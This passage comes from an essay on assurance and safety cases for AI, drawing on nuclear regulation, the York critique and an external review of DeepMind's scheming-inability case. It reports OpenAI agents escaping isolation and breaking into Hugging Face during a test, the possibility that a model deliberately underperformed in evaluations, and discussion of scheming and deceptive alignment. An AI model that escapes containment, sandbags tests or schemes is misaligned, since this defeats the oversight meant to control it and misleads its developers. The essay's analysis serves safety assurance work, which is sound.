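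They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where its probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasts. They then asked it about eight defeaters in the template. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being valid, and the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around fine-tuning, only 19%. Ten repeated runs differed little, so the procedure is reproducible. This is weak evidence that the answers are right, though, because 50 instances of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

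For the seven-day claim, Barrett and colleagues assigned invented confidences of 60% to 90% to seven components. Adding the doubts gave zero confidence in the claim, and multiplying the confidences gave about 17%. Because the inputs were invented, these results don't describe a real model. The reverse calculation is more informative. To be 95% confident in the claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component. The claim is only a small part of a full safety case.

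When Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example, they concluded that multiplication was the right method for it because each stage depends on the earlier ones. Their newer formulas therefore don't improve the result.

Barrett and colleagues also found that Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how strong evidence must be, so developers have to set their own thresholds. It requires developers to assess the risk of any doubt they accept. This is difficult when, for example, they doubt that monitoring will catch new attacks in time, because they have to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody can yet describe.

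They still recommended the method, because looking for defeaters and trying to estimate probabilities can improve a case even if the final figure is unreliable. Practitioners are more sceptical about the figures. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people, and Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of them had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

### The objections from York

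Feakins, Habli and Morgan, researchers at the University of York, think much of the work on frontier AI safety cases has gone wrong at an earlier stage. Their 2026 paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argues that this work relies on the name and reputation of safety cases but leaves out much of the practice that earned the reputation.

Their main complaint is that these cases focus on the decision to release a model. A developer tests a finished model, finds nothing dangerous and argues that it is therefore safe. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but an aircraft is safe because of decisions they make throughout its development. A safety case should record those decisions and the hazards behind them, and its owners should keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a document used only to approve what the company has already decided to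 do.

Feakins and colleagues also find claims that have evidence but no argument. One example is the claim in the UK institute's template that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Barrett and colleagues expanded this claim, and writing out the missing argument showed how much it required.

Bloomfield would agree with most of this. He and Rushby also put hazard analysis first, want an explicit argument linking evidence to claim, and do not consider testing sufficient. They differ from the York authors mainly in where they look for safety. The York authors want a case to cover how the developer trains the model, including changes that limit its knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their worked example deals with that knowledge and with deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Bloomfield and Rushby rely less on the model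 and concentrate on the system around it. They also use the same kind of case for safety and security, which the York authors describe as historically separate fields with significant differences.

The York approach has an advantage for harms that happen before release. A case limited to deployment would not have applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because they did so during a test. But a record of careful decisions is only as good as the knowledge behind them, and AI developers know much less than aircraft engineers about which choices prevent accidents.

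### Letting language models write the case

Assurance cases take a lot of skilled work, so companies will be tempted to give some of it to AI. In a March talk, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) reported some early experiments with this.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini Pro translated 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple subject-verb-object logical notation that software can process, then back into English for comparison with the originals. Of these, 101 matched directly, another 148 kept their meaning, and the other 36, about 13%, lost or changed it. For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" came back as just "complexities". The check can miss errors. If the model wrongly turns "someone performed the assessment" into "the assessment is adequate", the return translation will repeat the mistake.

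In another experiment, ChatGPT and Gemini extracted claims from an engineering project's report and looked for defeaters. Both found many sensible ones, including unsound tools, incomplete requirements and human error. Neither found the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, although they identified its general class.

He also tried a technique that biologists use to estimate fish populations, in which they tag one catch and count the tagged fish in the next. He estimated from the overlap between the two lists that there were about 70 defeaters, of which the models had found about 40. Bloomfield called the estimate speculative and warned that the models may have similar training data. If so, they will tend to find the same defeaters, and the estimate will be too low.

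The tested models date from early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the 13% is a poor guide to how often current models would make such errors. Bloomfield worries more that using models to write a safety case can displace actual thinking, whatever their error rate. British nuclear regulation treats a safety case as a way for people to show that they understand their system, and they gain much of that understanding by struggling to write it. He found the models persuasive and "somewhat addictive". A hospital that relied on them could have a flawless case for its dosing assistant but no staff who knew what to do if the scales broke.

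He therefore wants any trial of such tools to measure what the engineers understand afterwards, as well as how quickly and accurately they produce the case. He also thinks AI can be useful as a colleague that raises objections. Comparing the two models' lists had revealed different assumptions about what the case should cover, and refining his questions to them had clarified his own thinking.

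## Independent assessment, regulators and the choice of which risks to accept

Anyone who writes an assurance case for their own product, with or without a language model, has reasons to want the case to succeed. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore asks for two justifications before a computer may protect a reactor, one from the maker and one from people independent of the maker. Its inspectors follow the procedure in ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023).

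### The two legs of a nuclear justification

The maker has to demonstrate "production excellence", which means showing that it followed accepted standards from the first specification to the finished system, managed quality properly and tested every function. People who did not design the system carry out some of these checks.

The other leg consists of independent confidence-building measures. A team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished product, preferably with different methods from the maker's, and also reviews the design process and the test programme. It may analyse the source code or run statistical tests. To show with 99% confidence that a protection system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, testers need about 46,000 realistic, randomly chosen tests without a failure. A system that failed exactly once in 10,000 demands would have only a 1% chance of passing them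 all:

(1 − 0.0001)^46,000 ≈ 0.01

Strength in one leg can reduce what inspectors ask of the other, but both must be sound. If engineers use a technique to make up for a weakness in production, they can use it again as an independent check only if they apply it in a suitably different way, for instance by analysing the code with another tool. ONR is more lenient about statistical testing. Inspectors don't expect a repeat if the maker has already done it, but independent assessors must judge whether it was adequate.

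When the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the company must correct them, search its production process for the cause, check whether similar errors have arisen elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits the reliability that can be claimed for a computer-based safety system, even when the software is good. Without a robust justification, inspectors should normally accept a claimed failure rate no lower than about three in ten demands. With the best justification, the limit for any single computer-based system is about one failure in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection must add another system. Where the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of them uses a computer, ONR expects another to work without one.

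### What changes when the component is AI

ONR commissioned Adelard, the consultancy that Bloomfield helped to found, to study how well this procedure would work for AI. The results are in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) and *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026). Neither title page lists authors, but both documents build on a 2021 report whose first-named author was Bloomfield.

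Production excellence depends on accepted ways of doing the work. Adelard found that AI development is still experimental and varies with the algorithm, the data and the resources available, so good practice is hard to define. Any standard could quickly go out of date.

Adelard doubts that a settled standard would help much. In conventional software, each stage of development can catch faults made in the previous one, because engineers can trace a requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it. For a trained model, the training data effectively serve as the specification, and nobody can trace how they lead to a particular behaviour. Retraining a model to correct one error changes how it handles every other input, which may introduce new errors.

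Independent assessors face much the same problem. They can analyse the program that runs the model, for example to prove that certain errors can't occur while it is running. But they can often test the trained model itself only as a black box, by supplying inputs and watching the outputs. There are far too many possible images or video feeds to try them all. Assessors also can't assume that a model that handles two similar images correctly will handle everything in between, because its output may change abruptly.

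Adding a human supervisor doesn't necessarily solve this. The supervisor has to notice a failure in time to act, and a plausible wrong answer gives no warning. Adelard notes that organisations often use the person in the loop as a "liability sink", someone held responsible for problems they may have had no good way to spot.

Adelard calls these obstacles "effectively insurmountable with the currently available technologies" for all but the simplest applications. More capable models do not remove them, because the difficulty is in specifying and explaining behaviour.

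The reports do not rule out using AI in nuclear plants. British nuclear operators must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and an unreliable component can sometimes reduce the total risk. For example, an AI-guided robot that inspects a contaminated building in place of workers might get stuck once in 100 trips and still prevent harm, because each trip spares people a dose of radiation. The operator would have to show that the remaining risk is tolerable and that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce it further.

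Adelard recommends that the industry begin with uses that have little direct effect on safety, such as predicting when parts need maintenance. It would then move to components that conventional guards can keep within limits, then to those that are hard to monitor but have a safe state to fall back on, and finally to safety-critical components justified under ALARP. Adelard rates a component as riskier if its failures are hard to detect. When those failures would significantly affect safety, the difficulty of detecting them raises the rating from medium to high.

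The route map allows three to ten years for the more complex systems, and Adelard judges that the industry is still early in the first phase. It also suggests considering replacing the two legs with more detailed claims, arguments and evidence. The nuclear industry therefore doesn't yet have a finished procedure for AI that AI companies could adopt.

### Who decides what is tolerable

ALARP only helps once someone has decided which risks are tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby say that decision depends partly on who bears the risk and who receives the benefit. They trace the British approach to a public inquiry into nuclear safety. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) later explained how the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, makes such decisions.

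People accept different levels of risk from different technologies. They tolerate more deaths from cars than from trains or aircraft, for example, and Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are 100 times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby expect attitudes to AI to vary between applications and countries, and to change over time. Someone will also have to compare very different harms, such as distress among many chatbot users and an accident at an AI-controlled chemical plant.

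Scale makes this harder, because a minor risk can become intolerable when a system repeats it often enough. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). If each of them made one request a week and one request in a million went wrong, there would be 1,200 failures a week. At one in a billion, there would still be about one a week. To expect less than one a year, the company would need a failure rate below one in 62 billion. Most people would probably not accept 1,200 wrong drug doses a week, though they could accept 1,200 bad recipes.

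Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to consider how critical the decision is, as well as how critical the system is. They ask how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether it could then be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it can't recall the copies. Publishing the weights should therefore require more confidence than offering the same model as a service.

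They recommend that decision-makers hear counter-cases, structured arguments for the opposite conclusion, such as that a system is not safe enough. A counter-case can expose a technical mistake or show that people who agree on the facts reach different conclusions because they value different things.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Bloomfield has helped write counter-cases for a frontier model. He contributed to the method and writing of *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, in which a team used Assurance 2.0 to examine the published argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

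Google DeepMind had argued that a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming: the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. In the company's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to lack at least one of them.

The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike got past ordinary controls and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a single faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital also got past ordinary controls. It sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

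The CrowdStrike example seriously weakens the claim that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a less convincing example, because its losses were less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

The reviewers had to choose their own threshold for "severe" harm because the safety case did not define it. Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that deciding which harms are severe "is the purview of society". The reviewers replied that, until society agrees, the company must say which harms its case covers. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.

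They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that matters, which is that the model lacks these abilities in actual use.

The reviewers developed three counter-cases:

- The company had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed in tests, and the tests covered too little.
- Human oversight of employees is a poor guide to oversight of AI, which can work faster than people can check and repeat the same mistake on a large scale.
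- Testing the product is not enough without evidence about the company's development process and organisation.

In nuclear terms, the third objection is that the case lacks most of what production excellence requires.

The review shows that outsiders can find important gaps even with little access. The team's only contact with Google DeepMind was a clarification beforehand and a chance for the company to comment on a draft. The team also judged the paper by the standards for a deployment decision, although the company may have intended it only as research.

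The project is weaker evidence for Assurance 2.0, because one of the method's creators took part and nobody compared the results with a full review by another method. Two reviewers weighed the evidence using confirmation theory, one of the method's tools. They found that the exercise made them think carefully, but that its outputs were not directly useful. They published no numerical scores because the probabilities they needed were too subjective.

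### What Bloomfield and Rushby ask of governments

In October 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby made four requests to governments, regulators, funders and AI safety institutes:

- Direct regulation at the deployed system and its use, and encourage assurance cases that extend the "model cards" in which developers describe their models.
- Give priority to tools and evidence that help the people responsible for a risk to understand the hazards and benefits.
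- Encourage or require protective designs, especially in high-risk applications. These include external monitoring, diverse components, partitions between parts of a system, and mechanisms that fail safely.
- Concentrate on serious near-term harms from capable general-purpose AI, and give less attention to speculative long-term threats to humanity's survival.

They did not ask for licences or compulsory outside assessors. Bloomfield's support for outside assessment is clearer in the Google DeepMind review, which recommends that developers publish their safety cases and give trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential evidence.

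Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since promised the US government that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

This goes further than self-assessment, in which the developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides whether the results are good enough. How much further depends on what the auditors examine. If they look only at internal controls, they can confirm that a company follows its own procedures, but those procedures may be too weak. They may also miss hazards that arise when a customer builds the model into a product, which is where Bloomfield and Rushby most want regulators to look. The commitments are voluntary, whereas a British nuclear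 operator has to satisfy a regulator.

### AFGI and existential risk

The fourth request reflects Bloomfield and Rushby's most disputed view, that existential threats from AI are remote. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires "real intelligence", which current technology is far from delivering, and that humanity owes its power more to cooperation, society and culture than to intelligence. They call the focus on existential risk a distraction and say, without giving evidence, that it amounts to regulatory capture, in which an interested party steers regulators for its own benefit.

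Bloomfield and Rushby worry more about what they call AFGI, "artificial fairly general (or fairly good) intelligence", which is only a little more capable than the AI of 2024 and 2025. They expect it to cause unemployment where it is just good enough to replace people, and worse work where it isn't. It could also spread mediocre information and make people distrust institutions. None of this requires a malicious user, and they think it could reverse decades of human progress.

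Others expect far worse, including researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that human extinction is the expected outcome if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as suggesting a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually put the existential risk above 50%. Such estimates are personal judgements, and the gap between Hinton's two figures shows how uncertain they are.

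Calling the threat remote fits poorly with Bloomfield and Rushby's statement, in the same position paper, that existential threats need "massive assurance" even if their probability is low. If a regulator is 95% confident that dangerous AI is decades away, that leaves a 5% chance that it will come sooner, which is far too high to ignore when an error could end humanity. Bloomfield and Rushby would not let an aircraft manufacturer dismiss a catastrophic hazard just because an expert thought it unlikely.

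AI has also advanced quickly since they wrote. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026, public models could do so on tasks of up to 27 hours. Regulators therefore have to deal with systems that are more than "a little more powerful" than the AI of 2025. The figures do not show that AGI is close, because the tasks are largely software tasks and a 50% success rate is useless for a safety-critical system.

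Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it would happen this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) in 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

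The later dates give Bloomfield and Rushby some support. But in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that experts and superforecasters had expected too little progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the break-ins by AI agents intensified public concern about safety, and that warnings about existential risk were increasingly reaching the general public.

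Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism of the proposed protection is a better argument. They object that regulators concerned with existential risk rely on trivial tests and on safeguards inside the models, whereas the real defences would lie outside the system. This is a reason to demand much stronger protection, regardless of when one expects AGI, and external monitoring or partitions could help against both kinds of danger. Of their four requests, only the last depends on their forecast that AGI is remote, and it is the hardest to defend.

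### Whether engineering is enough

Bloomfield and Rushby present the safe use of AI as a difficult engineering problem, but a more tractable one than alignment. Long (2026), a doctoral student among the safety-assurance researchers at the University of York, disputes this for highly capable AI in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Long argues that people who try to apply established safety methods immediately run into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the field that studies the basic theory of goal-directed systems. As a result, Long argues, it is unclear how to use the methods or whether they work.

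Engineers begin a safety assessment by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. They miss risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too narrow, and have to deal with risks they can't control if it is too wide. They then assess the system's safety under the conditions they designed it for, and usually consider its intended use rather than attacks.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped their isolation, so an assessment that assumed they would stay isolated would have relied on conditions the agents could change. This problem does not arise with aircraft, which do not try to escape the conditions for which they were certified.

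Engineers can respond with stronger barriers, as Bloomfield and Rushby would recommend. But a barrier's strength depends partly on what the agent tries, and nobody has a theory that predicts this for very capable systems. Engineers can limit the possibilities for a drone in a fixed block of airspace without such a theory, but building barriers for a general-purpose agent with internet access still requires solving much of the scientific problem of predicting what it will try.
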